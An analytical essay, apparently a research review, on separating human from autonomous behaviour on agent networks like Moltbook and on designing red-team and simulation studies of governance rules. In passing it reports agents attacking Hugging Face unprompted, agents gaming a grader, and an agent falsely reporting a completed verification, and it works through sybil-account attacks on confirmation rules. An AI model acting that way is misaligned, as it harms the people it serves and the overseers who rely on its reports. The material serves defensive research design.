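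Comments with mechanical timing can still be part of a person's plan. Four Moltbook accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments Li first collected, almost all of them on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which is strong evidence of coordination. Li attributes it to a single operator, but found that the comments were more varied than usual, which would also fit several operators. Either way, the posting was automated but probably not autonomous, since a person probably decided to flood the site.

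### What the shutdown can show

Li relies mainly on the shutdown to show that the method works. The restart cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first. Li doesn't reconcile the 36.9% with the 54.8% reported elsewhere.

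Elsewhere in the same paper, Li attributes the high autonomous share after the restart to agents on timers coming back before their owners re-engaged. The two explanations contradict each other. If every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, the order of return mostly shows which owners were paying attention. An attentive owner may prompt an agent often, but may also have built one that runs well without prompting.

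Li also traced six of Moltbook's most famous themes to the first post that used certain keywords. Li could classify only four of these posts' authors by timing, three as irregular and one as mixed. Li stresses that none was clearly autonomous. But only 15.3% of classifiable agents were autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous agent about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it, which Li takes as a sign that people had been sustaining them. But references to "my human", a phrase Li traces to Moltbook's own suggestions to agents, also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, so the novelty may have worn off. People were plausibly behind the viral stories, but this evidence isn't enough to support Li's claim that the stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

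### Traces of the owner

Another approach is to compare agents with their owners. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 10,659 Moltbook agents to their owners' Twitter (now X) accounts and measured 43 features of both agents' and owners' writing, including topics, moral language, mood and style. On 37 of these features, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher.

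The correlations between agents and their owners are weak. The strongest, for the use of capital letters, was 0.174, and the median across all 43 features was 0.067. Some weakness is expected, because the researchers had at most ten tweets per owner, and in earlier work they cite, the consistency of one person's style across two platforms was only about 0.10 to 0.15. The resemblance also appeared in agents whose owners had written no public description for them. Luo and colleagues suggest that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use.

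The links could have arisen because some owners were writing the posts themselves. Luo and colleagues removed the 8.8% of agents whose daily patterns looked most human, and 36 of the 37 links remained. When they instead removed every agent with a CoV above 1.0 (20.1% of the sample), 32 remained. These results are reassuring but not decisive, because at least half the agents had made no more than two posts, too few to measure how much the gaps between posts vary.

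Luo and colleagues also say that influence can only have run from owner to agent, because the owners' tweets came first. But they collected each owner's latest tweets up to 7 February, including any written after the agent had started posting. An owner could have started tweeting about philosophy because their agent posted about it.

Owners' accounts suggest that they often steer their agents. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 owners for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, of whom 50 had changed their agent's setup and about two-thirds had done so at least weekly. One owner had told his agent to focus on affordable food, then noticed that it kept responding to the same things and told it to cover finance too. His instructions changed what the agent posted, though he didn't write the posts himself. Another said he didn't much care what his agent said as long as it earned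 karma, Moltbook's reputation score.

These owners aren't typical, because Lai and colleagues surveyed only those whose agents' writing stood out from other agents'. Fewer than one in five of the owners they contacted gave a usable answer, and people who tinker with their agents may be more willing to answer questions about them.

Even counting the people involved is difficult. Li cites a finding by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts ran 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost exactly one X account per agent and concluded that there were no bot farms. Part of the gap may come from which agents were counted, because most registered agents never posted. But one person with many empty X accounts would also look like many independent owners, and 71.1% of the owners' accounts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had a default picture and no biography.

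An agent's wording also depends on which model it runs on. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulated networks, software could identify which model had written a text 92% of the time, but which character the model was playing only 33% of the time. If two agents on Ruth's street write alike, it may be because they run on the same model, not because they have the same owner.

### Can anyone attribute a single post?

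Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that public data can never establish whether an agent wrote an individual post by itself or on its owner's instruction. For any post an agent might write by itself, an owner could have written a private instruction that produces the same text at the same time, and outsiders can't see those instructions.

That argument is sound as far as it goes, but showing that two explanations are possible doesn't make them equally likely. In terms of odds,

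odds that a person directed the post = odds before seeing the evidence × (chance of the evidence if a person directed it ÷ chance if nobody did)

Evidence is useful whenever the fraction in brackets differs from 1. Posts that arrive exactly on schedule at 4 a.m. are probably more common among agents left alone than among agents whose owners are prompting them. To find out how much more common, researchers need a set of posts whose origin they already know, and Li acknowledges having none.

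Zerhoudi and colleagues allow some exceptions. If an agent responds to unexpected news faster than a person could write an instruction, nobody dictated that response, though the owner could have told it months earlier to comment on any breaking news. A slow response doesn't show whether a person dictated it. Groups of agents can also differ measurably even when no single post can be attributed. A platform that published agents' instructions would remove part of the uncertainty.

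Some researchers limit what they claim. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) didn't check whether the Moltbook accounts it studied were non-human, and it applies its findings only to text that looks agent-written, whether machines or people wrote it.

### Researchers who joined the group

In a simulation, researchers can know which participant is human. Zhang, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Evolving Collective Cognition in Human–Agent Hybrid Societies*, built a community of 30 agents that had to discuss a planned waste incinerator. Ten were environmental advocates, ten supported economic growth and ten were neutral. A researcher then joined as a new resident and argued for either the environment or the economy, using either reasoned argument or emotional appeals.

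| The researcher's approach | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reasoned, for the environment | Nine of the ten neutral agents moved to the environmental side, and some economic supporters wavered |
| Emotional, for the environment | Drew the most agents at first, but had a weaker effect overall |
| Reasoned, for the economy | Largely failed with neutral agents and environmental advocates |
| Emotional, for the economy | Loosened some agents' positions, although they trusted the researcher less |

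Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents leaned towards environmental views whatever role they were given, and that a person succeeds most easily by pushing in that direction. The results fit this explanation, but if the lean is real, some neutral agents might have moved without any visitor. All four approaches involved a researcher, so comparing them shows which worked better but not how the 30 agents would have voted if left alone.

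The evidence is also weaker than the statistics make it look. The tests on agents' trust in the researcher treat the 30 agents under four approaches as 120 independent observations, but the agents all talked to one another, and the numbers are consistent with a single run of each approach. A live researcher also can't deliver four performances that differ only in the intended way. For example, someone who expects reasoned environmental arguments to work may argue them better.

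The 2026 version, Zhang, Song and Wang's *Beyond Preset Identities*, tested more models. Under emotional pressure that went against their leanings, advanced models changed their stance while reporting low trust in the researcher at a rate of 40%, compared with 0% for smaller models. If this holds up, asking Ruth's neighbours' agents whom they trust would be a poor way to find out who had influenced them.

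Both versions also put a researcher in a virtual café with ten agents whose roles ranged from owner to student. In the 2026 version, the researcher spent 75 steps there as a temporary worker, first watching, then joining in, then setting off a cultural event. Zhang and colleagues report that the agents dismantled their initial hierarchy. The researcher observing this also took part in it, so it is hard to say how much would have changed without a new colleague and an event to respond to.

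### An attack with no human attacker

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face without a human adversary directing them. A victim's logs can show what an intruder did to the victim's machines, but not whether a person ordered the attack.

The agents' own messages are more informative. The agent that cited "peers doing it" had noticed what the others were doing and treated it as a justification, but it might have done the same thing even if they hadn't. Agents in Check Point's experiment followed their teammates without ever mentioning them. Counting messages that cite peers could therefore overstate or understate peer influence. Measuring it would mean rerunning the test with agents that can't read one another's messages.

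Humans can also influence an attack that no human carries out. OpenAI had set up the test and given the agents their task. It's fair to say the agents carried out the attack, but that doesn't explain why they were in a position to do so.

### What a control run subtracts

Suppose 15 agents shun Ruth's agent after a person spreads a lie about her, and 4 do so in a matched run with no attack. The attack then accounts for 11 of the 15. Subtracting the 4 removes the shunning that comes from the model's habits, the owners' instructions and ordinary gossip.

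It would be a mistake to say that the person caused 11 cases and the agents caused 4. Suppose the researchers also run the street with agents that can't read one another's posts, and get these results:

| Agents that shun Ruth's | Nobody lies | A person lies |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't read one another | 1 | 3 |
| Agents can read one another | 4 | 15 |

The lie adds 2 cases when the agents are isolated and 11 when they can talk to each other. Nine of those 11 therefore need both the lie and the conversation, and stopping either would prevent them. There is no correct way to attribute some of the nine to the person and the rest to the agents.

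*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month, found that early hostile posts were followed by more conflict in later replies, and that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes. A person who posts one insult, or just upvotes someone else's, may therefore affect posts they didn't write.

The subtraction goes wrong if the attacker's influence persists into the control run. Suppose the attacker leaves on Sunday and the researchers use the following week as their control. If 14 agents still avoid Ruth's that week because they remember the lie, the attack seems to have added only 1 case instead of 11. This is a realistic worry because the false claims that Yu and colleagues studied survived almost unchanged after the liar had gone. Using the week before the attack as the control avoids this problem, but the difference between the two weeks then includes the effects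 of anything else that changed.

The control therefore has to start from a copy of the agents' memories made before the person arrived. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* did this with simulated attackers. With a human attacker, researchers can restore the agents but not the person, who will remember what worked last time.

A visitor may also change the agents just by being there. If the attacker chats to everyone for a week before telling the lie, comparing that run with one that has no visitor can't separate the effect of the lie from the effect of the chatting. Comparing it with a run in which a visitor chats as much but never mentions Ruth would help.

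### What the logs need to record

Nobody can copy Moltbook as it stood in January, so investigators of a live population depend more on logs. Public posts leave out most of the information investigators need.

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| What started each action: a timer, another agent, the owner's message or someone logging in directly | Whether a person set it off |
| The owner's instructions, with the time of every change | Whether the agent was following a standing order |
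| The platform's instructions at the time | Whether many agents changed together because the platform told them to |
| What the agent read and which memories it used before acting | Whether a person's words reached it through other agents |
| Copies of its memory before and after contact with a person | Whether the influence outlasted the contact |
| The exact model version | Whether an update changed the behaviour |

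The first row matters even in a small study, since people started most of the agents' actions in *Agents of Chaos*. The third row helps explain sudden shifts. Zerhoudi and colleagues report in *Form Without Function* that daily posts fell by 48% when Moltbook rewrote its checklist around 1 March. Someone who saw only the posts might have concluded that the agents had lost interest.

Such logs would contain a great deal about the owners. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of agents had revealed personal information about their owners in public posts, and the private instructions and memories behind those posts would presumably contain more. Investigators would need the owners' consent and a way to restrict who can read the logs.

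Even complete logs show only how something happened. Suppose a neighbour told his agent in March to warn people about cheats, and in May it accused Ruth's agent of cheating after reading another agent's post. The logs would show both the instruction and the post. To find out whether the agent would have made the accusation without the instruction, someone would have to restore its memory from before March and rerun it with the instruction left out.

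## Can either kind of test show that a governance rule works?

After the smear, Ruth's neighbours might adopt a rule that no agent hands over private data or money until two other agents have confirmed the request. Someone who later says the rule works could mean any of three things, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

| Claim about the rule | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|
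| Agents behave better with the rule when nobody attacks | Matched synthetic runs with and without the rule, and no attacker in either |
| The rule reduces harm from known attacks | The same scripted or recorded attacks on copies of the population with and without the rule |
| The rule holds against someone who knows it and tries to turn it to their own use | Attackers, human or simulated, who have read the rule, have time to adapt, and can do whatever a real attacker could |

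Replaying old attacks can make a new rule look better than it is. If the rule requires confirmation from other agents, an attack recorded before the rule was adopted will fail because it has no confirming agents, but an attacker who has read the rule will include them.

A single successful attack proves that an attacker can get round a rule, but not that the rule is useless, because the same attacker might have succeeded twice as often without it. Microsoft Research kept its reputation scores and rate limits on during every attack, so its results show that some attacks succeeded despite those rules, but not how much the rules prevented.

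### Rules among agents that mean no harm

Much of the synthetic work on rules uses a game about a shared resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known version, in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. Together, the agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A group survives if the fish last 12 months. Two other versions replace the lake, one with a pasture and the other with a river.

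Most of the models never got through the year. GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53.3% of its runs, or 8 of 15.

Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory, giving the limit above which stocks would shrink if everyone caught that much. This prompts the agent to ask "what if everybody did that?", and groups survived four months longer on average. The result is good evidence that the sentence helped these agents, but not that the moral question did. The sentence also gave them the result of a calculation that many of them couldn't do, and models that were better at the calculation survived longer even without the sentence. Giving some groups the number without the moral framing would distinguish between the two explanations.

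*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) has since tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a harsher version of the game in which agents write their own laws. In each round, the five agents fish, discuss possible laws, and write them as short computer programs. Software tries each law on a copy of the game, the agents vote, and any law that wins a majority stays in force. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and drops out for good if it can't cover a shortfall from its savings. A run succeeds if it lasts 12 rounds and no agent drops out.

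With plenty of fish, 21 of 40 runs succeeded without laws (52.5%) and 30 of 40 succeeded with them (75.0%). Rehm matched each run with laws to one without, and the laws improved the outcome in 12 pairs and worsened it in 3. Taken alone, that difference would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.035), but *p* rises to 0.21 after correction for the six comparisons made. When the lake could only just feed everyone, the success rate was 5.0% with or without laws. When it couldn't feed everyone, the rate was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

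The result also combines eight models with five pairs each. Five pairs can't give a *p*-value below 0.06, even if the laws help every time, so the experiment can't show whether they help agents on any particular model. It also doesn't test a particular law, because the agents wrote different ones in each run. Testing a catch limit would require imposing the same limit in every run. Rehm describes related work from 2026 in which Faulkner and colleagues added elected leaders to the same fishery, but the leader could only steer discussion, and each agent still chose its own catch.

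The measure of success matters as much as the number of runs. Rehm's agents could pass laws that removed a member, and a run still counted as a success if the others expelled someone before anyone starved. In the version that couldn't feed everyone, two changes each raised success from 2.5% to 27.5%. Letting the agents reason for longer produced 11 successes, and the group shrank in all of them. Giving the community savings at the start also produced 11, and in 10 of them all five agents were still there at the end. Ruth would prefer the savings, because her agent might be the one expelled, but the success rates alone don't distinguish the two changes.

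### Opponents that follow a fixed plan

Piatti and colleagues also tested how well cooperation held up against an outsider. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a way of sharing before a newcomer joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. Survival fell from 53.3% to 33.3% (from 8 of 15 runs to 5 of 15), but a difference at least that large would arise by chance nearly half the time.

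The newcomer was greedy but was not trying to wreck the lake, and a selfish agent that plans ahead should leave enough fish to catch later. In one run it took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it. An attacker trying to make the lake collapse would have had no reason to cut back. Piatti and colleagues leave human participants and more advanced adversaries to future work.

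An experiment on unwritten rules did use opponents that never give in. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a name from a list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last few rounds, and nobody told them they belonged to a group. Populations of 24 still settled on a single name, usually within 15 rounds.

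The researchers then added committed agents that always used a different name, and looked for the smallest share that could make everyone else switch. That share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the convention. In laboratory experiments with people, it was about 25%. On Ruth's street of 25 agents, an attacker might need as few as one agent or as many as 17.

Part of this range comes from differences in set-up. The 2% figure, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, is one agent in a population of 48 whose members remembered three rounds. The 67% figure, for Llama-2-70b-Chat, is 16 agents in a population of 24 whose members remembered five. Agents with shorter memories probably forget the old convention more easily. For most models, the new name also had to replace the old one within 30 rounds, and a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. All four models date from 2023 or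 2024, so the exact thresholds have little use now.

Some conventions were also much weaker than others. Populations running on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct abandoned one of them without any committed agents at all.

Critics have argued that results like this can't be distinguished from models repeating their training data, and that an agent's choice to reuse a successful name is trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks the uneven choice of names and the tipping points. The source of the behaviour matters less for testing a rule, because an agent that gives up a norm after half remembering a textbook game has still given it up. But the same agent might keep the norm on a forum that doesn't resemble the game. The names were also arbitrary letters, so the agents had no reason to prefer one. They do have reasons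 not to publish their principals' bank balances, so a norm of that kind may be harder to overturn.

### Loopholes without an attacker

Synthetic runs can also expose weaknesses in a rule when nobody is trying to exploit it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The agents search, message each other, make offers and pay, and the researchers can change how the market works between runs. The project also tests manipulation, but one of the main weaknesses it found requires no deception. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

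An obvious remedy is to hold all offers for a minute and then show them together in random order. A run with ten honest sellers would probably show that this rule helps the slower sellers. But if buyers also favour the top offer in the list, a seller who knows the rule has a reason to open more accounts. With one account each, all ten sellers have a 10% chance of being listed first. A seller who opens nine extra accounts makes 10 of the 19 offers and is listed first about 53% of the time. The run with honest sellers wouldn't reveal this problem, because none of them would open extra accounts.

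Rehm found a subtler weakness in how agents voted. Before each vote, they saw a preview that covered only the law's immediate effects. If a law would remove an agent in a future crisis, the preview showed no one being removed.

To measure how much this mattered, Rehm took a law that had passed in one run, varied when it would remove an agent, and had agents on all eight models vote on the versions. When the law would remove an agent immediately and the preview named that agent, 8.3% of votes were in favour, compared with 54.7% when the removal came later.

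Concealment explains only part of the gap. In a follow-up, a delayed removal won 55.0% of votes. An immediate removal won 15.0% when the preview gave only the number of agents removed and 9.3% when it named the agent. The delay therefore mattered much more than the name. Most voters had also noticed what the law did, since two-thirds of the reasons they gave for their votes on the delayed version mentioned the removal. Adding a line that stated whom the law would later remove lowered support for the delayed version to 32.6%, still about four times the figure for an immediate removal.

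These are shares of individual votes, not of laws passed. If five agents voted independently and three had to agree, the immediate version would pass about 0.5% of the time and the delayed version about 59%. Agents on the same model probably don't vote independently. In the actual runs under the harshest scarcity, the gap was smaller, with 6.2% of removal laws passing when the preview named someone and 34.1% when it showed no removal.

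The agent that wrote the original law presented it as a conservation measure, and Rehm doesn't describe it as an attempt to deceive. But someone who wanted Ruth's agent off the forum could exploit the same weakness deliberately. A red team might well have found that some removal laws pass more easily than others, but it took controlled ballots to show that the delay was the reason.

### Two confirmations and one attacker

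The rule that two other agents must confirm a request shows how far the three claims can diverge. Suppose another agent asks Ruth's agent for the household's bank balance. Besides these two, the street has 23 agents, all honest. Each confirms a genuine request within the hour 80% of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 10% of the time. If they decide independently, a given pair of them will both confirm a false request 0.1² = 1% of the time.

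Now suppose the attacker can register extra accounts, which always confirm his requests. The table compares three ways of choosing who confirms a request. All its figures follow from these invented assumptions.

| Who must confirm | Genuine requests that succeed | False requests that succeed, honest confirmers only | With 2 extra accounts | With 23 extra accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents that the requester names | 64% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
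| Two agents picked at random | 64% | 1% | 3% | 30% |
| Any two of three agents picked at random | 90% | 3% | 7% | 58% |

In a synthetic test with honest or scripted peers, the first two versions of the rule both cut the success rate of false requests to 1%. But if one attacker supplies the confirming agents, the version in which the requester names them gives no protection. It may do harm if Ruth's agent is less careful with a request that has passed the check.

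This is essentially how the attack with three false identities worked on Microsoft Research's platform. The attacker needed only ordinary registration. The platform had no formal rule about confirmations, so the attack exploited a habit of the agents. A formal rule that let requesters choose their own witnesses would have the same flaw. One agent also reported completing the verification, but the logs showed that it hadn't. A rule of this kind therefore has to be built into the platform's software, because a tester who relied on the agents' reports could record checks that never happened.

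Picking confirmers at random helps a good deal, but only if other rules support it. An attacker with two extra accounts has about a 3% chance of succeeding with each false request, and roughly an even chance of succeeding at least once in 25 requests. Limiting the number of requests would reduce that risk. Limiting each household to one account would remove the extra accounts, if the platform could enforce it. Microsoft Research suggests checking identity and whether sources are independent, but gives no results for either check.

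Even 23 honest households may not provide independent confirmations. If their agents run on one model, they may make the same mistakes. Two agents that each err with probability *e*, and whose errors have correlation *r*, both err with probability

*e*² + *r* × *e*(1 − *e*)

The GPT-5.5 agents' answers about false claims imply a correlation of roughly 0.85. With *r* = 0.85 and *e* = 10%, the 1% in the table becomes nearly 9%. The confirmers could also rely on the same bad source, as Doug and Mira did when they both asked an account that might have been stolen.

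A script could demonstrate most of these failures once somebody had thought of them. Researchers could tell a simulated attacker to open two accounts, then run the street simulation a hundred times to get a good estimate of the damage. The human attacker contributes by noticing that the rule doesn't specify whose agents must confirm.

### What attackers can't measure

The table also shows that 36% of genuine requests fail to get through within the hour under either version with two confirmers. A red team would barely notice these delays, because its members make few genuine requests. A simulation can count them if someone has measured how quickly real agents and their owners respond. But it is a poor guide to how annoyed people get, or to whether Ruth's neighbours would give up and switch the rule off. Ordinary people would have to use the system for a while to show that.

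Some effects also take longer to appear than most red-team exercises last. Agents that give confirmations may learn that saying yes ends the conversation sooner, and may approve everything after a month. Attacks can also make a population more cautious, as when cautious norms seemed to spread on Microsoft Research's platform. Researchers can run a synthetic street for a simulated year with the rule and again without it, though agents with short memories may never develop these habits.

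Human red-teamers are especially badly suited to comparing many versions of a rule. Testing twelve versions with eight runs each would take 96 fresh populations, and the attackers would have to forget what had worked in earlier runs. Rehm compared twelve versions of a ballot by keeping one removal law fixed and collecting 5,760 separate votes on it, with either one of eleven notes added or no note. A note saying that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning reduced support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, while a note saying that the removed agent would not survive reduced it by only 10 points.

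Such rankings may depend on a sentence elsewhere in the agents' instructions. In the same experiment, when the lake couldn't feed everyone, agents voted for their own removal 91% of the time if a note mentioned their duty to the community, but 2.5% of the time if it told them to follow their own interests. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with several wordings before concluding that one rule is better.

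Comparing more versions also requires more runs. Adding agents to each run can't replace them, because agents in the same run interact. If researchers compare ten versions of a rule with no rule, a common correction requires a *p*-value below 0.005 for each version. With matched pairs of runs, a version would have to do better than no rule in at least nine pairs and worse in none. Rehm's single votes don't need these repeated runs because the voters don't interact, but for the same reason the votes can't show what a law does to a community after it passes.

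Before relying on a simulation to choose a policy, researchers can test it on a policy whose real effect is known. In 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania didn't. Simulated restaurant managers in New Jersey should raise starting wages relative to those in Pennsylvania. If they also do so in a control run without the increase, the model may be repeating accounts of the case from its training data. Wages are an easy test because the law dictates them. Stronger evidence would be simulated managers hiring about as many people as the real ones did. Even then, success with fast-food restaurants would be only modest evidence that the simulation can rank rules for a street forum.

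### Could a simulated attacker learn to exploit the rules?

The attack on the confirmation rule isn't especially ingenious. A language model that read the rule and could reset the street after each failure might find the attack quickly, then try thousands of variations, more than any person would have the patience for. If so, simulation could test all three claims, and the third would no longer need human testers.

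There is some evidence that AI agents could be used to find ways round governance rules. OpenAI's GPT-Red and Google DeepMind's group of attacking agents both improved with practice, though they attacked single agents rather than the rules of a population. In DeepMind's mathematics study, some agents got round the rule against fooling the grader without being told to. Rehm's agents wrote laws whose delayed removals the preview didn't catch, apparently without meaning to. Agents that get round rules without being asked could probably also do it when instructed.

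But none of these experiments gave an attacker a population's rules and rewarded it for exploiting them. The opponent in the fishing game was merely greedy, and those in the naming game repeated a single word, so neither game could have shown whether an attacker could exploit the rules.

A simulated attacker is also limited to the actions that the simulator allows. Rehm's agents could change catch limits, penalties, savings and membership, but they couldn't bring in new members under false names, so an attacker there could never discover the false-name attack that worked on Microsoft Research's platform. Bansal and colleagues' market has a step for registering agents, so an attacker there might discover it if the researchers let one business register more than once.

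People attacking a live forum can do anything its software permits, including things its designers didn't anticipate. They can also act outside the software, for example by phoning a neighbour and asking him to approve a request. If a simulated attacker defeats a rule with a move that is also possible on the real forum, that should count against the rule as much as a human success would. But a failed simulated attack is little evidence that the rule works unless the simulator included the moves a person would have tried.

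## How would a study that uses both be designed?

Suppose Ruth's neighbours are considering a new rule. Under it, an agent could repeat an accusation about a trader only after two other agents, picked at random by the forum's software, had confirmed it from their own dealings with that trader. Researchers want to know whether the rule would stop someone from convincing most of the street's agents that Ruth's agent cheats.

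The study could give human and simulated attackers the same task against copies of the same 25 agents. Each kind of attacker would face the forum with the rule and without it, which takes four groups of populations, or arms. Two more arms would have no attacker.

| Step | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim and how to test it | Picking whichever result looks best afterwards |
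| 2. Define the attacker's knowledge, access and goal | Comparing an insider with a stranger |
| 3. Freeze a snapshot of the population | Mistaking a software update or an old quarrel for an effect of the attack |
| 4. Run copies with no attacker | Blaming the attacker for what the agents do anyway |
| 5. Run simulated attackers | Using people's time to find weaknesses that a script can find |
| 6. Let people attack fresh copies, with the same instructions, access and budget | Mistaking better conditions for greater skill |
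| 7. Replay the human attacks on further copies | Mistaking a lucky success for a reliable attack |
| 8. Give the next simulated attackers what people found | Paying people to find the same weakness twice |

### Before anyone attacks

The study needs a claim specific enough to test, such as that the rule reduces the share of two-hour campaigns after which most agents have adopted the lie. "Most" could mean at least 13 of the 24, and "adopted" could mean that an agent turns down a standard fair offer from Ruth's agent three days after the campaign. The researchers can make these offers in a separate copy of the population, so that the test doesn't affect the agents they are still following.

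The researchers then specify what the attacker knows and can do. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) does this clearly for tests of single agents. Its attacker can plant one piece of text where the agent may read it, but can't change the user's request or step in once the agent has started. In the street example, the attacker might control one household's account, know the new rule and see all public posts, but have no access to other agents' memories. If the study doesn't allow the attacker to phone the neighbours, it can't show that the rule would still work if he did.

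A study can also give attackers more feedback than a real attacker would get, but only if both kinds of attacker get it. In the human red-teaming contest run by Nasr and colleagues, for example, competitors could watch the target's reasoning and tool use as it worked, and software told them whether they had succeeded. Ruth's enemy would see much less.

The snapshot contains everything that could affect the agents' behaviour, including the exact model, their instructions and memories, the forum's posts and reputation scores, and the software. Shapira and colleagues upgraded their agents' software partway through the study, so early and late attackers faced different systems. Runs from the same snapshot can still end differently. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents held by the US National Institute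 of Standards and Technology (NIST) noted that AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions. This makes an incident hard to reproduce.

The runs with no attacker should also measure how well the agents do their ordinary work. Zhu and Yang warn that a low measured risk may only mean that the agent is too weak to carry out the attacker's task. An agent that can't follow a forum thread will fail both to spread a rumour and to sell Ruth's drill. If the rule stops the lie by stopping nearly all conversation, a count of completed trades will show it.

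### The same job for people and models

An "equal budget" can mean equal time, equal messages or equal money. In two hours a person might send 40 messages and a model 4,000, so equal time favours the model. Limiting each to 40 messages is closer to a test of skill, but it removes the model's main advantage. The researchers could run the simulated attacker twice, once with the 40-message limit and once with as much computing as they could buy for the cost of the human session.

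They should also record how success grows with the number of attempts. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies attacks on single models, notes that a fixed set of attacks can differ greatly in success, attempts needed and cost depending on the defence. Forty messages may be plenty for an attack to succeed without the rule but far too few with it. In that case the rule has increased the number of messages an attack needs, and an attacker who keeps trying might still succeed.

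Practice counts as part of the budget. If the simulated attacker can rehearse on ten copies of the street, so should each person.

Instructions alone can change what a red team finds, so the human and model attackers need the same ones. Writing them for people first is easiest. Feffer and colleagues started from instructions written for people because those meant for models are tied to particular software and hard to vary one feature at a time. They then added a line telling the model how many attacks to write and in what format. They also note that organisers may clarify the task in person without the published report mentioning it. Organisers can guard against this by answering questions in writing and sending every answer to all the attackers, including the model.

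The researchers should randomly choose which attackers face the rule. They should run the arms on the same days, so that a change at the model's provider doesn't affect only one of them.

### How many populations?

Each population gives one yes or no, which is whether most of its agents adopted the lie. The power of a study is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if that difference exists. For 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs about

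*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

populations, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates in the two arms and *p̄* is their average. The table assumes that one person spends one two-hour session on each population.

| What the study has to detect | Populations per arm | Hours for the two human arms |
|---|---|---|
| The rule cuts successful campaigns from 50% to 10% | 20 | 80 |
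| The rule cuts them from 50% to 30% | 93 | 372 |
| The rule cuts them from 50% to 10% for simulated attackers but only to 30% for people | 157 | 628 |

The last row is the question that most needs both kinds of attacker, and it is the most expensive. It compares two differences, each with its own uncertainty, so it uses another formula:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four arms) ÷ (difference between the two effects)²

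The sum is 0.80 and the two effects differ by 20 percentage points, which gives 157 populations per arm. Since simulated runs take few resources, the researchers could make the two simulated arms four times as large as the human ones. The human arms would then need about 107 populations each, or 428 hours. Even with unlimited simulated runs, each human arm would still need about 91 populations, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human arms.

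All these figures are low estimates. An exact test, which is safer for small samples, needs roughly 25 populations per arm in the first row and 103 in the second. The hours leave out recruitment, training and practice. A team of four attacking together would use eight person-hours per result instead of two.

With 80 hours of attackers' time, the researchers can find out only whether the rule has a very large effect on human attacks. If the rule cuts the attackers' success rate from 50% to 30%, a study with 20 populations per arm would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time, so a non-significant result would be little evidence about whether the rule helps.

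Smaller effects and comparisons of many rules are better left to simulation. Testing ten versions of the rule against no rule, with 93 populations each, takes 1,023 populations. People would need 2,046 hours to attack them all, about a year of full-time work. Puelma Touzel and colleagues spent about $10 to simulate a day with 20 agents, and at that price the same 1,023 runs would cost roughly $10,000 if each lasted a day. (Correcting for ten comparisons would raise both figures.)

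The researchers can therefore screen the ten versions in simulation and use the human sessions to test the best one. But a version may rank first because the simulated attackers missed an obvious way around it. Researchers would catch some of these mistakes by having people attack the leading versions in a few exploratory sessions before the main test. Those sessions shouldn't count towards the 40 in the main test, because the researchers will have used them to choose the rule.

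### Attackers who come back

Forty sessions require 40 people if nobody takes part twice, and skilled attackers are scarce. If ten people do four sessions each instead, a very good attacker may win all four, so the sessions aren't independent. If the correlation between the outcomes of one person's sessions is 0.3, the 40 sessions give about as much information on the overall success rate as 21 sessions by different people.

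Repeat attackers can still be useful for comparing the forum with and without the rule. If each attacks equally often under both conditions, differences in skill largely cancel out. The analysis then has to compare each person's results under the two conditions.

The order of the sessions can still bias the results. Suppose the rule does nothing, and people succeed in 20% of their first sessions and 40% of their second because of practice. If everyone attacks the unprotected forum first, the rule will seem to double the attackers' success. If half attack the forum with the rule first, both conditions will average 30%.

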